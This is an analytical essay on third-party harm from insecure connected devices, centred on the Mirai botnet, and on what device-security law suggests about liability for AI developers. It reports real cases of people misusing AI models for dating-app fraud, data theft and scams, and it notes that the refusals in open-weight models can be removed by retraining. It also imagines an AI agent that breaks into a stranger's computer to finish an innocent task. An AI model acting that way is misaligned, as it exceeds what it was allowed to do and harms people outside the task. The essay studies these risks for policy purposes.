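# What connected-device security rules teach about making AI developers responsible for harm to third parties

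## Background: insecure devices, misused AI models and the people they harm

A connected device is a consumer product that connects to the internet or a home network, such as a camera, a router or a TV box. Each one is a small computer, and a stranger who gains control of it can use it without the owner noticing. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices that one attacker controls. Attackers commonly use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic so that its real users cannot reach it. The victims usually have no relationship with the makers, sellers or owners of the devices.

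Since 2020, several governments have made the makers of connected devices responsible for basic security. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now pose a related problem, because some people use them to defraud, rob or spy on others who never dealt with the model's developer. How useful the device rules are as a guide for AI depends on what went wrong with the devices. The best-documented case is a botnet called Mirai.

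### The Mirai botnet

Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. Its creators ran a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks to people who host servers for the video game Minecraft. *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), a retrospective by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that Mirai's creators attacked such servers themselves to sell this protection.

Mirai could infect a device whose owner had made no mistake beyond leaving it as it came out of the box. An infected device probed random internet addresses for machines that accepted logins through Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a computer remotely. When a machine answered, the infected device tried up to ten factory-set username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. Some of the passwords were as simple as "admin" or "12345", and many belonged to identifiable models of camera, video recorder,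 router or printer. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name, shut down rival malware and scanned for more victims while it waited for orders to attack. Restarting the device removed the infection, but Mirai could infect it again as long as the factory password remained.

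In 2017 Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and identified Mirai's probes because each repeated the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number. Probes came from 55 million different addresses over the seven-month study. Because home connections change address often, that figure greatly overstates the size of the botnet, so the researchers counted the machines scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure Mirai held 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after twenty hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

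The study's timeline suggests that a software flaw in home routers, rather than the password list, brought Mirai to its peak of 600,000 devices. The jump to that number followed the appearance on 26 November of a variant that exploited the flaw. Most accounts repeat the peak figure, and *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* credits it to the password list, although its author, Bursztein, is also a co-author of the study. Factory passwords built a botnet of perhaps 300,000 devices, which was more than enough for the attacks that made Mirai famous, but a ban on such passwords would have done nothing about the router flaw.

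One early target was the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, which Mirai hit in September with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) reports that Akamai, which had been protecting the site, dropped it because of the cost of the attack. The site took four days to come back. On 30 September, one of Mirai's creators published its source code, and other people were soon running their own botnets.

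Somebody used one of these copies to attack Dyn on 21 October. Dyn ran part of the Domain Name System, which gives a browser the numerical address it needs when a person types the name of a website. If browsers cannot look up a site's address, people cannot reach the site even when its own machines are working. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn between late morning and late afternoon, Greenwich time. Most were for bursts of about 25 seconds, in which the devices flooded Dyn's servers with requests to open a connection. Floods of one hour and five hours followed, and in the evening the operator ordered one of ten hours.

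Dyn called Mirai the "primary source" of the attack and estimated that there were about 100,000 infected devices, according to Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016). The measurement study largely supports Dyn's attribution. About 71% of the attacking addresses matched machines that the researchers had seen scanning for Mirai, so some other machines may also have taken part. In *The DDoS Attack on Dyn’s DNS Infrastructure*, Kephart tracked the effects from the monitoring points of ThousandEyes, a network-measurement company. At the height of the attack, about three quarters of those points got no answer from Dyn, and even sites only loosely tied to Dyn slowed down or failed. Many people could not open services such as Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter.

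Dyn may not have been the intended target. Several commands included Sony's PlayStation network along with Dyn, and the same botnet attacked other gaming services throughout the day. Bursztein concludes that the famous websites were collateral damage in a dispute between gamers.

The financial losses fell on organisations that had nothing to do with cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *Minor Behind 2016 PlayStation DDoS Attacks* quotes the US Department of Justice, which listed Dyn, Sony and Southern New Hampshire University among those that lost advertising revenue or paid for repairs. Sony estimated its own loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue, but no total for all the victims is public. The harm also crossed borders. In September 2016 half of the infected devices were in South America and Southeast Asia, with the most in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets over the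 following months were in the United States. A US rule on cameras sold in the country would have missed most of the infected devices.

### Why neither buyer nor seller paid for security

Economists call a cost like Sony's an externality because it falls on people outside the sale or use that caused it. Sony was a third-party victim, an organisation harmed by a product it neither bought nor used.

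A few weeks after the attack on Dyn, the security technologist Schneier (2016) explained to the US Congress why the market would not fix insecure devices. Owners had wanted a webcam with good features at a good price, and a hijacked webcam keeps working and gives no sign that it has taken part in an attack. Sellers had moved on to newer models. Neither buyers nor sellers lost anything from the weakness, so they had no reason to pay to fix it. Schneier called the result "a form of invisible pollution" and added that the cameras and recorders used in the attack could not be patched and would stay online for years.

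Even a buyer who understood the risk perfectly would gain little by paying more for a secure camera, because the attack would hit somebody else. Censys, looking back ten years later, puts more weight on public ignorance, saying that people mistake a working connection for a secure one and never change the factory settings. Ignorance is surely part of the problem, and better information might help, but information does not give owners a stake in a stranger's website or the means to act. Makers usually ship a device's built-in software as a single signed file, so an owner who learns of a faulty component has to wait for the maker to release a new version, which may never happen for an old product.

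The variant that attacked home routers in late November 2016 was badly written, and it knocked some 900,000 routers belonging to Deutsche Telekom customers offline instead of quietly adding them to the botnet. This time the harm fell on a company that had paying customers and could update their routers remotely, and it patched them quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues found that several European networks that had risen sharply in the ranking of infected networks that week had fallen back by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom had both a motive to act and a working update system. Both were missing in the case of the cameras used to attack Dyn, so the episode cannot show which mattered more.

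Internet providers, as well as device makers, could act against infections. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had held more than any other, fell by 98.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that some providers intervened.

Lawmakers nevertheless focused mainly on manufacturers. California's law on connected devices took effect on 1 January 2020. Later that year, the US Congress passed the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which covers devices the federal government buys. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations, together called the PSTI regime, have been in force since 29 April 2024. The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, in 2024. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, and its full duties apply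 from December 2027.

### General-purpose AI models and their misuse

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude. A single model can draft a letter, write software or hold a conversation while playing a character. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and first releases it.

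Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and customers send it requests, so the provider can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it.

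Whether a model is hosted or open-weight largely determines what its developer can do about misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of the model to harm someone else. Measures meant to stop harmful use are called safeguards. Some are part of the model itself, which the developer trains to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The provider of a hosted model can use all of these and tighten them at any time. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, only the trained refusals go with it, and that person can retrain the model to remove them.

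Both companies publish accounts of misuse they have detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest recent case of harm to outsiders. A studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and advertised them as fully human, then used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep writing. These people were customers of the apps, had no dealings with Anthropic and did not know that a model was answering. Some of them told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing inside a single conversation revealed the fraud.

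Other victims were further removed from the AI developer. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective used Claude in a series of data thefts. They broke into one software provider and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Those passengers had about as little connection to the AI developer as Sony had to a camera factory.

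OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and for posing as police officers to collect invented fines. The network may have reached hundreds of targets. In messages to each other, the scammers mentioned individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm the sums.

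The evidence on misused AI models is thinner than the evidence on Mirai. Independent researchers could count the devices Mirai infected because they could detect each one scanning. Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable view of misuse. The published cases are those that developers caught and chose to describe, and Anthropic presents its own as the most notable, not as typical. These cases show that third parties are harmed, but not how often or how much in total.

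The studio paid the provider for Claude, and the harm fell on the people on the dating apps, who, like the people harmed through the cameras, had no part in the sale. Unlike the camera owners, who were unwitting bystanders, the studio was the wrongdoer and wanted exactly what the model gave it. Such customers will never ask for better safeguards and may well look for weaker ones.

Some exceptions look much more like Mirai. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, the codes a customer's software uses to call a hosted model. The keys' owners were as innocent as the camera owners, though they had more reason to notice, since any use of a stolen key adds to the usage on its owner's account.

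A provider of a hosted model also knows far more about how its product is used than a camera maker did. Anthropic and OpenAI traced these operations, banned the accounts and warned others without waiting for a victim to sue. Their control is limited, however. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to design a mass-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. It banned the account, but this did not affect the finished platform, which ran on AI models installed on its operator's own premises.

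### Three routes to harm

An AI model can come to harm a third party by three routes, and they put different people in a position to prevent it.

In misuse, a person uses a model, as the developer released it, against someone else, as the dating-app studio did. The developer chose the safeguards that the person got past. If the model is hosted, the developer or another provider also handles the person's requests as they arrive.

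Alteration occurs when someone changes the model before the harm, for instance by retraining it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This person, called a downstream modifier, may be a criminal, a hobbyist or a company with a legitimate product in mind. The developer can then argue that the harmful model was no longer the one it had released. The strength of that argument depends on how easy the change was and whether the developer should have expected it. The Malian platform is not clearly a case of alteration, since Anthropic does not report that anyone had altered the local models.

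The remaining route is harm that nobody asked for. An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent given an innocent task might break into a stranger's computer because that seemed a quick way to finish. If someone directs an AI to cause harm, that is misuse, however much of the work the AI does. In one of the ShinyHunters thefts, for example, AI agents did nearly everything, but it was still misuse because criminals had assigned them the job.

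Mirai resembles both misuse and alteration, because the attackers exploited the cameras as sold and then installed their own software. In each case a wrongdoer came between the maker and the victim. The device rules address that situation, so their lessons apply mainly to misuse and alteration. An agent that does damage without being told to is more like a heater that catches fire, since no wrongdoer is involved, and that case is useful mainly as a comparison.

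## Deciding whether the developer is best placed to prevent the harm

Several parties besides the attacker could have done something to stop the attack on Dyn. The makers could have given each camera its own password, the owners could have changed the passwords, internet providers could have cut off homes with infected cameras, and Dyn could have bought more capacity. A lawmaker has to decide which of them should carry a legal duty. Economists' standard test is to put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

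### The cheapest-preventer test and the Hand formula

The test goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1960 about neighbours whose activities conflict. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) uses the classic example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. Suppose the fires destroy $1,000 worth of crops a year. The railway could prevent them by fitting spark guards for $600, or the farmer could plant clover, which hardly burns, and earn $200 less. Coase's argument implies that the farmer will plant clover whoever is legally responsible, and that the law affects only who pays for it. A farmer who bears the loss will plant clover to save money. A railway that has to pay for burnt crops will give the farmer $300 to plant it, because that is less than the spark guards would cost.

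This works only if the parties can find each other and bargain easily. Brian Krebs could not have bargained with the owners of the cameras used to attack his website, because before the attack neither knew the other existed. Where nobody can bargain, the choice of who bears the loss also determines who has a reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi therefore concluded in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Dean applies the same reasoning to connected devices in *An Exploration of Strict Products Liability and the Internet of Things*.

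The cheapest precaution may still cost more than it is worth. The usual check is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard. Care is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a $100 precaution removes a 1% chance of losing $50,000, it saves $500 on average and is worth taking. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. US courts use a similar comparison to judge whether a product's design is defective, as Dean explains, and they set the cost of a safer design against the risk to society of leaving the safety feature out.

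### A unique password for every camera

Suppose a maker plans to sell 100,000 cameras. To give each one its own password, it has to generate the passwords, load them at the factory, print them on labels and answer calls from buyers who lose the label. If this costs 50 cents a camera, B is $50,000. Say that if the cameras share a password, there is a 10% chance over their working lives that somebody uses them in an attack that costs outsiders $3 million. The $3 million is slightly more than Sony's estimate of its own loss from the attack on Dyn.

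The expected loss is then $300,000. Unique passwords would prevent only part of it, because attackers also exploit software flaws. If the passwords cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 4%, they reduce the expected loss by 6% of $3 million, or $180,000, which is more than three times what they cost.

These figures are assumptions, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. The passwords would still be worth having at $1.50 a camera. They pay for themselves at 50 cents if they lower the chance of an attack by 1.7 percentage points.

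A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes one maker's passwords would prevent a whole attack. The attack on Krebs's site came from about 24,000 devices, a small fraction of those Mirai controlled at the time. If only one maker secures its cameras, the attacker can use other makers' cameras instead, and outsiders lose about as much as before. That maker could correctly say that its $50,000 prevented almost no harm, and any other maker acting alone could say the same. Better passwords prevent much of the harm only when most makers adopt them, which is a reason to bind all makers with one rule instead of judging each one's precautions separately.

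Such a rule could make a difference even if it reached only a few firms. In *Superspreaders* (2021), Rodríguez, Noroozian and colleagues traced 31,950 infected devices in 68 countries to 70 manufacturers, nine of which accounted for almost half the infections. The manufacturers were much the same from country to country. National rules would still miss devices sold abroad, as Schneier acknowledged in *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (2016), which lists manufacturer liability among the possible remedies.

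### What owners lose and what they can do

Owners could help prevent the harm for free by changing a password, but they have little reason to bother. In 2018 four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to estimate what a hijacked device costs its owner by infecting devices with the Mirai malware in a laboratory and measuring the extra electricity and data they used. Only two of the devices they had bought, a video recorder and a camera, could still be infected, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). The recorder's power use rose by less than 1%. The camera used upwards of 13% more power when connected by cable and sent a little over 6 megabytes of data in half an hour.

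The researchers then used their cost model to estimate that the attack on Krebs's site cost a total of $323,973.75 for the 24,000 devices, or about $13.50 each. Krebs reported the estimate on KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the site that the attack had knocked offline, and suspected that it was too high. Most of the total is estimated bandwidth cost, and the researchers agreed that an owner without a data cap might never see that cost on a bill.

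Two devices are a weak basis for such a precise total, but the owner's loss was small, and the total probably overstates it. By comparison, Akamai estimated that continuing to protect the site would have cost millions of dollars. The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to rent the devices. An owner who stood to lose $13.50 might pay 50 cents for a better password if the chance of a hijacking was above 4%, but one who would lose only a little electricity would not.

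Some owners may want to secure their devices anyway, and governments encourage them with security advice. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) observed 28 people in the Netherlands trying to follow two pieces of official advice, to change the default password and to check for updates. Each person tried both on three devices from a set of six best-sellers that included a camera, a printer and a smart speaker. That made 168 sessions of up to about ten minutes, 84 for each piece of advice.

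No participant reached the kind of password the advice described, a publicly known one that comes with the device. In 50 of the 84 password sessions, participants instead found the password for their online account with the manufacturer, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. In 33 sessions they found no password setting. In the remaining session, the participant reached a PIN on the printer that was unique to that unit.

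The update sessions went somewhat better. In 38 of 84, people determined whether the device's own software was up to date. In 19, they got only as far as the phone app that controls the device but thought they had finished. In the other 27, they found no update at all.

The password result reflects the advice as much as the people, because the researchers could not find a shared password on any of the six devices either. The study therefore does not show that the owner of a 2016 camera would have failed to change a shared password. It does show that owners are badly placed to judge whether a warning applies to them. The researchers told everyone at the start that a setting might not apply to a given device, yet no participant concluded that one did not apply, and half of them blamed themselves.

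The update result is cleaner evidence, because all six devices had a way to check for updates. Ordinary households probably do worse than the participants, most of whom had a higher education and all of whom worked on devices that the researchers had already set up. The average password session took almost six minutes. At $15 an hour, that is nearly $1.50 of the owner's time, about three times the assumed factory cost of a unique password, and it did not improve security.

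Owners of devices infected by Mirai could not count on much help from the manufacturers. Rodríguez and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 70 companies that made these devices and found that 43% gave some procedure for changing the password and 53% offered a software download. Some other weaknesses cannot be fixed by owners at all. Censys still counts more than 500,000 machines online that run Boa, a small web server discontinued in 2005. On a typical device, only the manufacturer could replace it.

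### What internet providers can do

An internet provider can match the address of an infected device to a customer, which a victim cannot do, and it has a way to get that customer's attention. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), a randomised trial with a European provider that had several million customers.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, researchers randomly assigned an internet provider's customers with a Mirai infection to three groups. The provider put 40 of them in quarantine, where they could open only 41 approved sites and saw a page of instructions for cleaning their devices. It emailed another 40 about the infection and told 43 nothing for 14 days. After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who got the email and 74% of those who were told nothing. The difference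 between the last two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 74% is probably so high because Mirai disappears when a device restarts. Quarantine therefore cleaned up only about seven more customers in every 40 than doing nothing. But it worked much faster, with a median infection of 26 hours, compared with 66 hours without any notice. Speed matters because a botnet's strength depends on how many devices it controls at once.

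The researchers also could not explain why so few customers were reinfected. In the laboratory, most vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within an hour of a restart, but only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier showed a new infection in the following five months. Many customers had not understood the problem, and about a third of those in quarantine said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does not remove malware from a camera. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Turcios Rodriguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial with 177 infected customers, in which 24% of those notified took all five recommended steps, although 92% took at least one.

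Evidence from many more providers supports this. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) followed 342 providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020. Providers with similar numbers of subscribers could differ a thousandfold in infections. Closing the network ports through which Mirai spread had no significant effect, but general clean-up work seemed to help. Mirai infection rates were 48% lower among the quarter of providers that had done most to reduce other device malware than among the quarter that had done least. The study was observational, and well-run providers may differ in other ways that keep infections down.

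Quarantine costs the provider money and mainly benefits third parties. More than half of the quarantined customers in the randomised trial called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got an email. Some quarantined customers ran small businesses from home and complained of lost income. Çetin and colleagues concluded that providers might not adopt quarantine widely unless governments made them partly liable.

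For passwords, the maker can prevent the harm with the least effort, because it makes one change at the factory while a provider has to deal with infected households one by one. For insecure devices already in people's homes, the provider may be better placed.

### The case for a duty on AI developers

Like the camera maker, a developer that hosts its own model decides how the product behaves. It also handles the traffic and can cut off a customer, as the internet provider can. And it can change the model for everybody at once, without waiting for thousands of owners to install an update.

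The developer also has information that others lack. Apart from the studio itself, only Anthropic could look across the studio's account and had a chance of noticing the thousands of personas used in the dating-app fraud. No single conversation revealed the fraud, and the people paying to write to the personas couldn't see the whole account. A developer can also test what its model can do before release, when outsiders have access only if the developer grants it.

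The clean-up rates from the quarantine trial do not apply to AI. An infected household wants its connection back and has no interest in running a botnet, whereas a fraudster who loses an account wants to carry on and can open another. The closest equivalent to the household is a customer whose access key was stolen, who also has good reason to cooperate. AI providers do have the same weak incentive to act, because monitoring costs money and can annoy paying customers, and many of the people it protects are strangers.

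Developers and their customers could try to settle this by contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate terms for each commercial use according to its risk. The contract could protect the developer from lawsuits in return for compensating outsiders. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that an injured bystander has not signed the contract. The reader argued that what bystanders would accept depends on what they could claim without a contract, and that the developer can invest in safety far more easily than they can. The proposal has the same weakness as Coase's argument, because the people who bear the loss take no part in the negotiations.

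### When the user is the wrongdoer

The owners of hijacked cameras were careless at worst, but the dating-app studio meant to deceive people. A commenter on Wentworth's essay thinks this difference defeats the case against the maker. A single design change can guard against carelessness, so that users don't have to be constantly attentive. But a user can refrain from malice without effort, and a malicious user will look for a way around a safeguard. On this view, the wrongdoer is the one who can most easily prevent the harm.

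That is true but of little use to a lawmaker. Fraud and data theft are already crimes, and one more duty will do little to deter people who are anonymous, abroad or penniless. The test is useful only for choosing among parties who would respond to a duty. Wentworth says something similar in the comments, where he proposes that the maker compensate the victim and then sue the wrongdoer for the money. If the wrongdoer can't pay, the loss stays with the maker, who could have checked the customer or bought insurance.

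The commenter replied that the next in line will more often be the victim. It is cheaper to put an heirloom in a vault than to make a backpack that cannot carry a stolen one. This argument is stronger for some victims than for others. The software provider that the suspected ShinyHunters criminals broke into could have protected its own systems, perhaps for less than it would cost an AI developer to recognise every intrusion, but airline passengers cannot protect the airline's records. Even Krebs, who understood the threat as well as anyone, could not have paid for his own defence if it cost millions. Where the developer and the victim both have a precaution worth taking, a lawmaker can apply the Hand formula to each, and a duty on one need not excuse the other.

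### Safeguards that also block legitimate users

Removing a shared password from a device sacrifices little, because the password only makes the device somewhat easier to set up and repair. But an AI model's harmful ability is often the same as its useful one. A model that can find a way into a network helps both defenders and attackers, and one that plays a character convincingly suits both novelists and romance scammers. Critics of developer liability therefore expect it to ruin good products. One compared it to making Adobe liable for teenagers who forge driving licences in Photoshop, and predicted that legal graphics software would then be bad forever.

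Wentworth replies that liability is not a ban. Adobe would charge slightly more for Photoshop and might try to make it detect pictures of licences, or would pay for the harm if customers hated the checks enough. This is plausible for small, frequent harms, but Hyperdimensional doubts that liability does much to prevent extreme ones, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks.

The Hand formula can account for dual use if the burden, B, includes what legitimate users lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 10 million requests a year about breaking into computer networks, nearly all from people who test or defend systems. A filter would cost $300,000 a year to run and would wrongly block 1% of the legitimate requests, about 100,000. If each wrong block costs a user $5 in lost time, users lose $500,000 a year, which brings B to $800,000.

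Without the filter, criminals would use the model in 20 intrusions a year, each costing outsiders $200,000, for a total of $4 million. The filter stops half of these intrusions, but half of the criminals it stops succeed with another model, so it prevents $1 million in losses. The filter is worth having, but only by a small margin, as the table shows by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Burden per year | Loss prevented per year | Is the filter worth having? |
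|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| The filter wrongly blocks 2% instead of 1% | $1,300,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| 70% of the stopped criminals switch, not 50% | $800,000 | $600,000 | No |
| Verified security firms bypass the filter | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

The last row assumes that verified firms had suffered four fifths of the wrong blocks, that checking these firms costs $100,000 a year, and that no criminal obtains a verified firm's access key.

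Large errors would change the conclusion here, though not in the password example. Before requiring such a filter, a regulator needs to know how often it blocks the wrong people. A way to exempt trustworthy customers may be more useful than a stricter filter.

The legal rule can also distort the choice. If the provider must pay for misuse but not for wrong refusals, it will want the filter in every row. The provider will ignore the $5 that each blocked user loses, except to the extent that customers leave over it. It also saves money whenever a criminal moves to a rival's model, although the victims are no better off.

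### When a blocked user switches models

With the other assumptions unchanged, the filter stops being worthwhile once more than 60% of the criminals it stops succeed elsewhere. The true share is hard to measure because a provider cannot follow a banned customer to another company's model. Switching is possible, though, since the consultant in Mali designed the surveillance platform with Claude but ran it on locally installed models.

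Every developer could argue that criminals would switch to a rival's model, just as every camera maker could point to its rivals' cameras. The answer, as with cameras, is to judge the precaution as if all developers of comparable models had to take it. Criminals could then switch only to models outside the rule, such as foreign ones or copies they had already downloaded. Those may be weaker or harder to set up, and the precaution prevents harm whenever a criminal gives up or achieves less as a result.

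A botnet needs thousands of devices, so each camera maker that improves its passwords leaves the attacker with fewer to recruit. A fraudster using AI, by contrast, needs only one adequate model, so a single capable model outside the rule can undo more of the benefit than a single careless camera maker could. A duty on developers achieves little unless their models can do something harmful that freely available models cannot.

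The case for making the developer responsible is also weaker for open-weight models. The developer loses control of the model once people have downloaded it, so its best chance to prevent harm is before publication, when it can still test the model, train it to refuse harmful requests or decide not to release it. After that, a company that hosts the model for others, or someone who retrains it, may be able to prevent a particular harm more easily.

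## Dividing duties among those who make, alter and distribute a product

The company whose name is on a camera may not have made it. Another firm may have designed it, a third may have written its software, and an importer may have brought it into the country. Lawmakers who want to make "the manufacturer" responsible have to decide which of these companies that means, and what the others must do if that company cannot or will not act.

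### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the UK's PSTI regime, a company is a manufacturer if it makes a product, or has one made, and sells it under its own name. A company that puts its name on somebody else's product is also a manufacturer, as the UK government explains in its guidance for businesses, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*. A supermarket that sells an own-brand camera therefore has a manufacturer's duties, even if it has never seen the camera's software.

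The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has a similar rule and adds one about alteration. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties for the altered part, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. A security fix normally does not count. A reseller who loaded its own software onto a router and gave every unit the same password would probably count as its manufacturer, even if the change took little work.

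It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a modification is substantial. The European Commission published guidance in July 2026 that covers substantial modification, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is more than 80 pages long and is not binding, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes.

### Importers, shops and a tracker with no name

Under the UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, a manufacturer that learns of a breach must fix it, stop further sales and tell the enforcement authority. These duties do not help if the manufacturer is abroad and does not respond, so the Act gives the importer duties over the manufacturer's failures as well as its own. An importer that knows, or ought to know, of a breach must contact the manufacturer. If a fix looks unlikely, it must take all reasonable steps to keep the product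 from reaching customers, and it must warn the authority and the shops it supplied. Without the words "ought to know", an importer could avoid these duties by never checking for breaches.

The Cyber Resilience Act will also require checks before a product goes on sale. The importer must check that the manufacturer has assessed the product, drawn up the technical file and applied the CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU rules. The shop must check the mark and the accompanying documents. Neither has to take the device apart, so these checks are more likely to catch a manufacturer that ignored the law than one that lied on the forms.

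Importers and shops must also tell the authorities, and users where possible, if they learn that a manufacturer has closed and can no longer meet its duties. A closure can easily go unnoticed. Qardio, which made connected health monitors, apparently stopped shipping in late 2024, but customers reported that its website kept taking payments until August 2025. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) came across the case while compiling *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, an annual survey for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body.

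Walmart's website also listed a GPS tracker for vehicles that had no brand, and a second product with a brand whose website sold trousers. A regulator, or a researcher who wanted to report a flaw, could not easily find either manufacturer but could find Walmart. In the EU, a shop will have to check that the importer's name and contact details appear on such a device, its packaging or its accompanying documents.

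### What the retailer samples show

The survey includes a small test of what shops stock. For each shop, Panesar and colleagues checked whether up to 15 manufacturers of popular connected products had published a vulnerability disclosure policy (a statement of how to report a security weakness and what response to expect). UK law requires manufacturers to publish this information.

| Shops | Manufacturers with a policy, 2024 | Manufacturers with a policy, 2025 |
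|---|---|---|
| Currys | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| John Lewis | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Argos | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Smyths Toys | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Tesco | 9 of 10 | 11 of 15 |
| Amazon UK | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Three US chains, combined | 29 of 64 | 35 of 45 |
| Five EU retailers, combined | 43 of 70 | 58 of 75 |

The three UK shops that scored 100% may still sell products that don't comply. Even if the researchers had picked the 15 manufacturers at random, a shop where 18% of manufacturers had no policy would score 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty. They picked best-sellers, so the result reflects what most customers buy better than it reflects obscure brands. Among all 491 manufacturers in the survey, only 41% had a policy. The test also didn't cover passwords or updates.

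It is even harder to tell whether the duty on shops caused the improvement. The US chains, which have no equivalent of the PSTI regime to follow, improved more than the British shops. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, since the researchers counted 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 and only the top 15 a year later. Manufacturers also tend to sell the same devices in many countries, so a policy written for Britain affects the American figures too. Some of the new policies mention the UK law by name, which suggests that the law influenced manufacturers. The counts do not show whether any shop dropped a manufacturer for lacking a policy.

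Amazon UK had the lowest score of the 14 retailers. The comparison with Currys is not exact, because Amazon lists so many products that the researchers searched its site by keyword. But a shop that chooses a limited range can check its suppliers more easily than a marketplace where thousands of outside sellers list their own goods.

### Free software and its stewards

Much of the software in devices is open source, meaning anyone may read, use, change and share its code. Volunteers write some of it, and many would probably stop publishing their code if the Cyber Resilience Act treated them as manufacturers.

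The Act avoids this by attaching most duties to commercial supply. People who contribute code to a project they do not run have no duties under it. Free software that earns its makers no money is not "on the market". A company that builds such software into a product it sells must check the component with due care and deal with the component's weaknesses for as long as the company supports the product. For example, a company that puts the abandoned Boa web server in a new camera after December 2027 will be responsible for dealing with its weaknesses.

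The Act places "open-source software stewards" between volunteers and manufacturers. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. Regulators cannot fine it for breaking these rules.

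Open-weight AI models look like candidates for the same treatment, and a non-profit laboratory that publishes a model for research is in a similar position. Large companies often would not qualify, because the Act counts free software as commercial if the supplier uses it as a platform to earn money from other services, and a company may well give away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

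The light duties on stewards also depend on another party having heavier ones. Open-source code usually reaches a household inside a camera or router, and the company that sold the device is responsible for it. But a fraudster can download an open-weight model and use it the same day, with no manufacturer in between. Applying the steward rules to AI would therefore leave nobody with the heavier duties in the cases where misuse is most direct.

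### Developers, modifiers and the one-third criterion

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung identify the companies and people who handle an AI model. After a developer trains the model, a downstream modifier may alter it. An application maker puts the model into a product such as a chatbot or a dating app. A host makes it available to others, as a download or as a service. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, serves them to customers and runs a store for applications built on them.

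Altering a model costs far less than creating one, so there are many modifiers. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, listed more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which appear to be altered versions of others.

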